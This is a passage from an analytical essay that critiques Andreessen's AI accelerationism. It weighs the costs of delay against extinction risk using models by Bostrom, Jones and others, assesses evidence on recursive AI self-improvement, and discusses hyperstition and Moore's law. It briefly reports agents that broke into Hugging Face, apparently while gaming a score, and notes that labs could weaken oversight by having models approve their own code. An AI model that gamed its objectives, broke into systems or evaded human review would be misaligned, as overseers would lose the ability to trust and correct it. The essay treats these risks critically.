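The spiral runs on energy as well as intelligence, and Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each. If 8.2 billion people each used a thousand times that, the total would be more than half the solar power the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of it would end up as heat and would warm the planet by more than 30 degrees, even if the energy came entirely from carbon-free reactors.

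Andreessen says the manifesto's enemies are ideas, not people. He blames a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" that goes by names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". His list of enemies also includes monopolies, central planning, universities' "ivory tower" and the precautionary principle, which holds that people should not take an action that might do serious harm until they have good evidence that it is safe. He says, without citing a source, that many of these ideas derive from communism. He also says the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power, although legal scholars usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution. Instead of references, he lists more than fifty names for readers to look up, including Jezos, bayeslord, the fictional character John Galt, and Land.

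The argument has some merit in the case of nuclear power. Coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have, so countries that burned coal because they feared reactors probably lost lives through caution. Medicine has similar cases. American patients waited years longer than Europeans for some uses of beta blockers, a class of heart drug. But delay can also save lives, and both effects have to be counted. In 1960 an American official, Frances Kelsey, held up the approval of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

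Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that preventing an AI which would have saved lives is "a form of murder", but he doesn't count the deaths AI might cause. His examples of preventable deaths are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. The argument works well for cars. Crashes kill over a million people a year, and if a self-driving car proves safer than a human driver, keeping it off the road will kill people. Its faults would also be visible and limited. But this is a reason to approve safe cars quickly, and it has little bearing on whether to train a much more capable general system.

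"Murder" is also the wrong word for failing to prevent a death. If it were the right word, an investor who put money into a photo-sharing app instead of malaria nets would be a murderer too.

### What a year's delay would cost

Neither essay estimates how many lives are at stake, but a rough estimate is easy to make. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, rounded here to 60 million. The world population is about 8.2 billion. If advanced AI ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths that it could have prevented, or 0.73 per cent of everyone alive. If the AI killed everyone instead, all 8.2 billion people would die. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would therefore save as many lives on average as it lost if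 it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.73 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to about 9.3 per cent.

Other assumptions give lower figures.

| What AI would do | What counts | Loss from a year's delay | Loss from extinction | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End all death | People now alive | 60 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.73 |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | People now alive | 6 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.07 |
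| Give each person ten extra years | Remaining years of people now alive | 600 million years | 410 billion years | 0.15 |
| End all death | People now alive and a thousand years of births | 60 million lives | 138 billion lives | 0.04 |

The calculation in years takes into account that most people who die are old. If AI cured their illnesses but did not slow ageing, they might gain ten years each. Extinction would take about fifty years from the average person, the forty Bostrom estimates people have left plus the ten AI would have added. If AI stopped ageing as well, the break-even would rise back to about 0.7 points, because somebody who died during the delay would lose as many centuries as somebody who died in the extinction. The last row assumes births continue at today's rate of about 130 million a year.

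Whether a year of delay could cut the risk by 0.73 percentage points depends on how large the risk is. O'Neill and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 per cent of computer scientists put the chance of catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. If the risk is 10 per cent, the delay would have to remove about a fourteenth of it, rising to nearly three quarters if the risk is 1 per cent. If the risk is below 0.73 per cent, even removing all of it would not make up for the delay. These estimates are opinions, and nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces the risk.

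The same arithmetic counts against an indefinite ban. If the risk is 10 per cent and only people now alive matter, a delay of more than about fourteen years would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it made AI perfectly safe. This again assumes that AI would end death.

A year's delay to AI would probably hold up medicine by less than a year. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. An AI that designed it in a second would have saved at most two days. AI could save far more time by picking out drugs that are likely to pass their trials, since around nine in ten now fail. But people would still have to run the trials, build the factories and get the doses to patients.

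Andreessen also argues for speed because China will win the race if America slows down. This argument is in tension with the claim that delay costs lives. If Chinese laboratories would develop the same cures anyway, an American pause would cause few deaths, because patients could take the Chinese drugs. It would also add little safety, because the dangerous system would still be built. The strongest case against America pausing alone is therefore that the pause might achieve nothing or give power to a worse government, and neither concern depends much on how many people die each day.

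### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom worked out the largest version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), twenty years before Andreessen. He pointed out that a civilisation with very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives around other stars, so every year of delay in settling space wastes an enormous number of possible lives. He nevertheless concluded that people who want the greatest total happiness should put making the technology safe ahead of developing it quickly.

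His reason is that the stars will last a very long time. If they can support life for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten million years.

This result depends on treating the failure to create a happy person as a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject that premise, since a couple who decide against a third child haven't killed anyone. Even for readers who accept it, the calculation favours delay only when delay makes survival more likely.

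A longer delay might not be safer, since people face other dangers while they wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching an advanced AI against the continuing risk from things like nuclear war, which a safe AI might reduce. In this model, the best time to launch is when safety is improving at the same proportional rate as the other dangers threaten civilisation. If those dangers carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, another year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points, however many people might live in the future. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model supports a limited delay, which might be quite short if AI safety research has stalled or the world has become very dangerous.

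### Counting only people alive now

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves out future generations and asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares developing AI to having a dangerous operation for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. The paper is the most favourable treatment of fast AI development by a philosopher who takes the risk of extinction seriously.

He first compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that a successful launch would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, so they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If success gave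 people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people who want to slow AI down need to dispute this, because most of them aren't proposing "never". Bostrom's next model lets people choose when to launch. The expected number of years a person has left, if the launch comes after *t* years, is

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t)) / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

The first part is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well, multiplied by the 1,400 years that follow. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and P(t) is the risk that the launch kills everyone, which falls by a fixed proportion each year as research improves safety. These are some of the best waiting times that Bostrom calculates:

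| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless when safety barely improves, and soon unnecessary when it improves very fast. The longest waits come in between.

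The model overstates the deaths from short delays. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting, more than three times the 62 million that his own daily figure implies. Most deaths come late in life, so far fewer people would die during a delay of a year or two than the model assumes. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best delay of about eight months at Bostrom's death rate, but about eight and a half years at a rate of 1 per cent, which allows for the present population getting older.

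The answers also depend a good deal on what people value. When the risk is 50 per cent and safety never improves, people who care equally about every future year should launch at once. If they discount the future by 3 per cent a year, so that distant centuries count for little, they should never launch. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, they should again launch immediately. The best date also differs between individuals, because a healthy student can wait ten years for a safer launch but an 85-year-old with heart failure can't.

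The later models in the paper divide the wait into the time before developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and the time between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the second period, because researchers can then test the actual system. He sums up the best plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the technology is ten years away and the starting risk is 50 per cent. If people could choose, they would do best to skip all ten years and then pause for 1.3 years. Under these assumptions, the launch would still have about a 26 per cent chance of killing everyone.

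In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading is right about the first part of the plan, which calls for developing advanced AI sooner. But this advice depends on a burst of safety progress at the end, and Bostrom assumed the size of that burst rather than measuring it. If the burst is small, rushing would lose ten years of useful research.

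The second part of the plan conflicts with effective accelerationism because it requires someone to be able to stop a finished system from going into use, and unrestricted competition makes that harder. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, and he notes that any lead is currently only a few months. He also finds that tests improve the outcome when developers launch after good results and wait after bad ones.

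Accelerationists can find more support in Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, development might move to less careful countries, or enforcement might become oppressive. A pause meant to be short might never end. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that it leaves out other important considerations. A reply in the comments, apparently his, adds that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered.

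### Trading growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much danger people should accept in return for getting richer. In his simplest model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that raises everyone's consumption but might end humanity in any given year. When the planner switches it off, the danger ends and people keep their gains. The planner should carry on as long as

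g > δ × v

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If g is 10 per cent, δ is 1 per cent and v starts at 6, the risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption a year. The growth adds 10 per cent, so the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The planner switches the AI off when v reaches 10.

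How soon this happens depends on people's aversion to risk, which economists write as γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years before stopping | 40 | 4.5 |
| Final consumption, compared with the start | 55 times | 1.6 times |
| Chance of extinction along the way | 33% | 4.4% |

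With a fairly small change in attitude, the planner goes from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to running the AI for only a few years. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the planner never switches the AI on with either attitude. With γ at 2, the planner would accept a total risk of only about 14 per cent even for infinite wealth, because wellbeing has a ceiling and people are already most of the way to it.

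As Bostrom notes in summarising Jones, the planner accepts far more risk if AI also reduces ordinary mortality than if it only increases wealth. This is because a second car is worth less than the first, while an extra decade of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the one before it. Any argument for taking large risks therefore depends mostly on the hope of medical progress, and general promises of abundance add little to it. However, none of these results supports unrestricted speed, because they all require that the planner can always switch the AI off.

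### When people cannot undo the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, industries can adopt the technology at different times, and if a disaster happens, some of those using it won't be able to go back to the old one. Nobody knows at the start whether the danger is real, but the longer the economy goes without a disaster, the more likely it is that the technology is safe.

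They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people become more confident. More surprisingly, if the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. Its biggest benefits lie in the future, so starting early gains comparatively little, while an industry that can't reverse its adoption may be stuck with a very powerful source of harm. Firms left to themselves adopt too early because other people bear part of the damage.

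This caution depends on two assumptions, that people learn about the danger while they wait and that some mistakes are permanent. If firms could always return to the old technology at no cost, they could try the new one at once and give it up if it went wrong. If people could learn only by using the new technology, they would learn nothing by waiting, and somebody would have to adopt it first, preferably in an industry where failure does little damage. The model also fits extinction badly, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

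For most of the lives in Andreessen's examples, this supports a limited delay that varies by use. A hospital can reasonably try a program that reads X-rays early, under supervision, because it can go back to its radiologists if the program makes mistakes. But a company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download can't get the copies back.

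## Whether AI systems are improving themselves

Estimates of what would be lost by delaying AI assume that it will keep getting better, and accelerationists expect AI systems to do more and more of the improving themselves, as Land expected of capital. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Accelerationists tend to treat three claims as one: that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up compounds, and that the results get better by human standards without anyone correcting them. But AI could speed up research without the speed-up compounding, and a process that compounds could still produce systems nobody wants.

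### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, wrote the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which many accelerationists could agree with. He defines it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

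Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is easy to question. If the first machine designs one that is better by a half, the next improves on that by a quarter, the next by an eighth, and so on, improvement never stops, but no machine is ever even two and a half times as good as the original. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection more generally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Good also compares his machine with a single person, but no single person could design a modern computer chip, so a machine could be cleverer than any engineer alive and still be worse at designing machines than the industry that built it.

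In a passage that Gizmodo reprints, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition is less famous than his intelligence explosion. He had written in 1959 that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. He therefore didn't think a machine's skill at designing machines would by itself determine whether people benefited.

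### A model of the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. The ideas in its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before, and speeds up if it takes less.

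Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts this into an equation that economists use for research in general. Let S be the level of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of S = θ × E^λ × S^(−β)

Here θ is a constant and λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves at half the percentage rate for the same effort.

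Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). If λ − β is positive, software improves faster as it gets better. Each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the last. Eth and Davidson think AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, so the table starts from that rate.

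| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 10.1 years |

At 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so even an infinite number would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first, or just under four years. At −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit. Software would still become a thousand times as efficient in about ten years, so even a slowing loop could change a great deal.

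Nothing real can improve without limit, so λ − β has to fall at some point. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reached its limits. A range this wide mostly reflects how little is known about those limits, and the results of simulations based on it can't be more certain than the range itself.

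### What the returns have been

Most researchers report the ratio λ/β, which they call r. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, which is whenever λ − β is positive, but r alone doesn't determine by how much. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25 and the difference is 0.2, as in the table. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has the same r with a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32. The difference is only 0.08, so each doubling takes about 95% as long as the last, and the whole series takes more than nine years. *GATE* also allows for uncertainty of about a factor of ten in β, which is enough to turn the acceleration into a slowdown.

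The best data on r come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much playing strength each change adds, and researchers can convert that gain into the extra computing time that would have produced it. The developers also record how many tests they run, which is a fair measure of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses these records to estimate r for Stockfish and gives rougher estimates for four other fields. Eth and Davidson report its central values for those four fields.

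| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.08 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logical puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The chess range is calculated from the published standard error of 0.15. Each of the others rests on a single figure for average progress, compared with the number of people publishing in the field. The estimates also measure slightly different things. The one for computer vision is based on the cost of training a system, while the model uses the cost of running one. Epoch AI estimates about 0.25 to 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, so the returns to work on software do look unusually high. It is unclear whether they are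 high enough for the loop to speed up, and the estimate for the field with the best data falls just short of the level required.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is higher, roughly 1 to 4, because efficiency figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the supply of chips stops growing. This second adjustment is central to the debate, because the historical figures count all the progress as the researchers' work, even though the researchers were also getting far more computing power for experiments.

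Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that computing power makes up about two thirds of the input to AI research and labour the other third. If so, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises total research input by only about a quarter. The effective return then falls by a factor of about three, to below 1, and self-improvement slows down.

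That estimate assumes that laboratories can partly make up for missing chips with more thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, thinking easily replaces experiments. The second accounts for the larger training runs needed each year to test ideas at the frontier, and it implies that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips. There is not yet enough data to tell which model is right.

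Eth and Davidson reasonably reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient training would also shorten the months it takes to train each new model. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. Some of those improvements would have helped little without the bigger computers that arrived at the same time.

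### What AI does in the laboratories

Nobody has yet handed AI research over to AI, so the returns in the model apply to a future in which that has happened. Laboratories can measure how much AI helps their research now, and by almost any count that help grew quickly in 2026.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, reports the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and if these were lenient, both figures are too high. The rise is therefore better evidence than either figure, as long as the models were equally lenient throughout.

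The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, its agents' total running time was less than its research staff's working time. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

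These figures measure how much AI the researchers use. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many people they could replace. An agent that spends a day on something a person would finish in an hour adds a full day to the count. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, leaving out sessions whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did.

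Outside researchers ran a harder test in July, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026). They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. They gave the agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

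Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a rival answer harshly. The main agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. Still, this is the only one of these measurements in which outsiders chose the task and people who knew the subject marked the work.

Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving as well. It compared them with human researchers at making decisions during AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than finding a question worth asking, but it is part of the same skill.

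### From busier to faster

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development get smaller as the measure gets closer to actual progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR said 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's September system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

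Part of the gap is probably wishful thinking. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster, but the tools had slowed them down. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

The rest follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a process has several steps and only one gets faster, the others soon take up nearly all the time. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times as fast. The week's work then takes 64 per cent of a week, so the researcher is only about 1.6 times as productive. If Claude did a quarter of Anthropic's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research as a whole would go about a third faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the slow step at Anthropic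 is now human code review, since people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, builds this problem into a growth model. In the model, AI can improve by becoming cheaper to run, which gives a laboratory more artificial researchers, or by becoming able to do tasks that only people could do before. The model treats research tasks as complements, so more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A million extra copies of a system that can't choose good research questions therefore help much less than a slightly better system that can. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which would slow self-improvement further.

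AI does speed up AI research, and two failed papers are not enough reason to deny it. But the speed-up in research as a whole looks much smaller than the speed-up in coding, and nobody outside the companies can measure it well.

### Whether the speed-up compounds

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and multiply three numbers:

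1. The return to research, which they put at about 1. The computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, and research effort has been growing about threefold a year too.
2. The gain in ability from better algorithms. Doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. The gain in research effort from each extra point, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

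They then work out how large the third number would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, and get about 15 per cent per point. For comparison, they take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That comes to about 9 per cent per point, and reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

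The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which the computing power needed falls to a tenth each year. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the formula's threshold drops to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But they think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey figures, spread over the same 16 points, give only 2 to 4 per cent, which is below both thresholds. The evidence leans against a self-sustaining loop at present, though not by a wide margin.

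An average over 16 points also obscures any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI has other uses for its chips, so it must think the agents are worth running.

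If the loop did cross the threshold, it might not stay past it. AI helps most with problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster on a given chip, but these gains can run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, which can become at most twice as fast. They expect progress to come in spurts, slowing when AI exhausts one kind of improvement until people, or better AI, open up another.

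They also model a financial loop, in which better AI earns more, the earnings buy more chips and data, and these produce better AI. This is the closest thing in this literature to what accelerationists call techno-capital. In principle it can sustain acceleration even if the research loop can't. The financial loop is plainly at work within a single company, although investors still fund much of the spending in the expectation of future returns. There is less evidence of it in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

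In the equations, whether such a loop runs away depends on a few numbers that could fall on either side of a threshold, and some of them change from year to year. Land assumed that it must run away. Anthropic also seems to regard the question as open. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, efficiency keeps rising while people keep control of the direction, or AI reaches full recursive self-improvement. It considers a stall unlikely and places itself in the second.

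### Faster and better

In the growth equation, S rises whenever the software gets better at whatever S measures, and the equation would be the same if S measured a harmful skill such as fraud.

Some systems have improved themselves with hardly any human correction. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and within hours was beating Stockfish. Nobody had to tell it which moves were good, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Stockfish's developers also rely on game results when they keep the changes that win more games. In such cases, speeding up the process also speeds up improvement, because people agreed beforehand on a standard that a computer can apply.

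Much of AI research cannot be checked automatically. A laboratory can test this way whether a program runs or a model scores higher on a benchmark, but not whether an assistant gives wise advice or whether a research question was worth six days. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the "broad" ones that matter in the rest of the economy. They think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term. Mathematics and software might then improve quickly while messier work improved slowly. Gains in one could spill over to the other, but their model does not require this.

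A system that improves by maximizing a score may learn how to raise the score instead of how to do the task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been doing this, and more resourceful agents would not necessarily have behaved better.

The laboratories don't claim that their systems get better by human standards on their own. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It adds that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it can't assume safety research will keep up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A company that believed the process corrected itself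 would be unlikely to publish such statements. OpenAI could have commercial reasons to exaggerate the power of its technology, but it has little reason to invent doubts about its ability to control that technology.

An accelerationist could answer that people will stop checking the agents' work once mistakes become rare enough. For some kinds of work that is probably right. Programmers long ago stopped checking the machine code that their compilers produce, but they did so after decades of comparing what compilers did with what they were supposed to do. At Anthropic the human reviewers are now the slowest step, so a laboratory in a hurry could speed up research by having Claude approve Claude's code. The laboratory would then lose one of its main ways of finding out whether the new code does what people want.

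## Promotion and self-fulfilling prediction

AI research still depends on people for money, chips and ideas, so accelerationists could speed it up by convincing enough of them that very powerful AI is coming soon and that they should help to build it. Nick Land and his colleagues at Warwick had a theory of how predictions become self-fulfilling, which they called hyperstition. *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, by Avanessian and Hennig, explains the word as a blend of "hype" and "superstition".

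### How a prediction could make itself true

In an interview in Orphan Drift Archive's *Hyperstition*, Land defines a hyperstition as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". A superstition is merely a false belief. A hyperstition may also start out false, but the people who believe it act in ways that make it true. For AI, the circuit would run like this:

1. Somebody predicts that machines will soon do most jobs.
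2. Investors and engineers believe it.
3. The investors fund AI companies, and the engineers leave other work to join them.
4. The companies build better systems, which make the prediction more believable, and more investors and engineers arrive.

The original version of hyperstition was stranger. A 1995 list, which Orphan Drift Archive attributes to Land, gives it four features. The first is that the idea makes itself real, and the others include time travel and a call to the "Old Ones", the monstrous gods of H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Only the first is a causal claim that anyone could check.

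A prediction can be self-fulfilling even if the person who makes it doesn't want it to come true. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI. Altman credited him with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind to get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, but if he was right, Yudkowsky's warnings had sped up AI more than any accelerationist slogan, and had done so years before e/acc existed.

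Sociologists study the same process under the name "sociology of expectations". Brown and Michael (2003) argue that expectations matter most before a product has shown its value, because investors have no other basis for their decisions. In their example, clinical biotechnology, disappointed hopes also badly damaged the reputation of some companies and professions. According to Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, a successful promise needs an urgent problem that the technology would solve and backing from specialists whom outsiders trust.

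Joly also explains how a promise can become hard to reverse. Once a technology receives funding, its users learn to handle it better, suppliers make parts that fit it, and larger production makes it cheaper. Rival technologies that received no early funding then look inferior, partly because nobody worked on them. He cites genetically modified crops, which drew agricultural research away from ecological farming methods. A technology's success can therefore seem inevitable even though it happened because people backed it.

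But promises often fail even when they attract funding. Joly reprints a 2004 speech in which an American official said that nanotechnology might feed the hungry, clean up pollution and help the blind to see, and that halting it would therefore be unethical. Andreessen made nearly the same argument about AI in 2023. Since 2004, the US government has spent tens of billions of dollars on nanotechnology. The technology has produced useful things, including the fatty particles that carry some Covid vaccines into cells, but it hasn't ended hunger or pollution.

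### Moore's law

The standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction in technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on the chip with the lowest manufacturing cost per component would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this on a graph with five points. The forecast came true. People now usually quote the law as a doubling every two years, or every eighteen months.

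Mollick (2006) shows that Moore's law looks more accurate than it was because people kept changing it. In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980. He expected a new kind of memory chip to keep up the old pace until then, but it proved too sensitive to natural radiation, and progress slowed almost at once. His graph also omitted the chips from 1965 to 1968 because they fell well below what was technically possible. When his partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977, he didn't explain the gap, and readers saw almost twenty years of smooth growth.

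The later record is more impressive. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. By then the industry was planning around the law. If companies expect the same date, they can all prepare for it. A company that makes chip-printing machines, for example, needs to know when its customers will want finer circuits, since a machine will have no buyers if it arrives two years early and will leave a new factory idle if it arrives two years late.

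*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Moore and his associates promoted the law because Intel depended on other companies' materials and equipment. They also created the national and international roadmaps that set targets for the whole industry. According to this history, Moore designed the law to drive innovation and sell chips. But Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his 1975 forecast. The two accounts disagree mostly about the early years, and the roadmaps are good evidence that the forecast had become a target by the 1990s.

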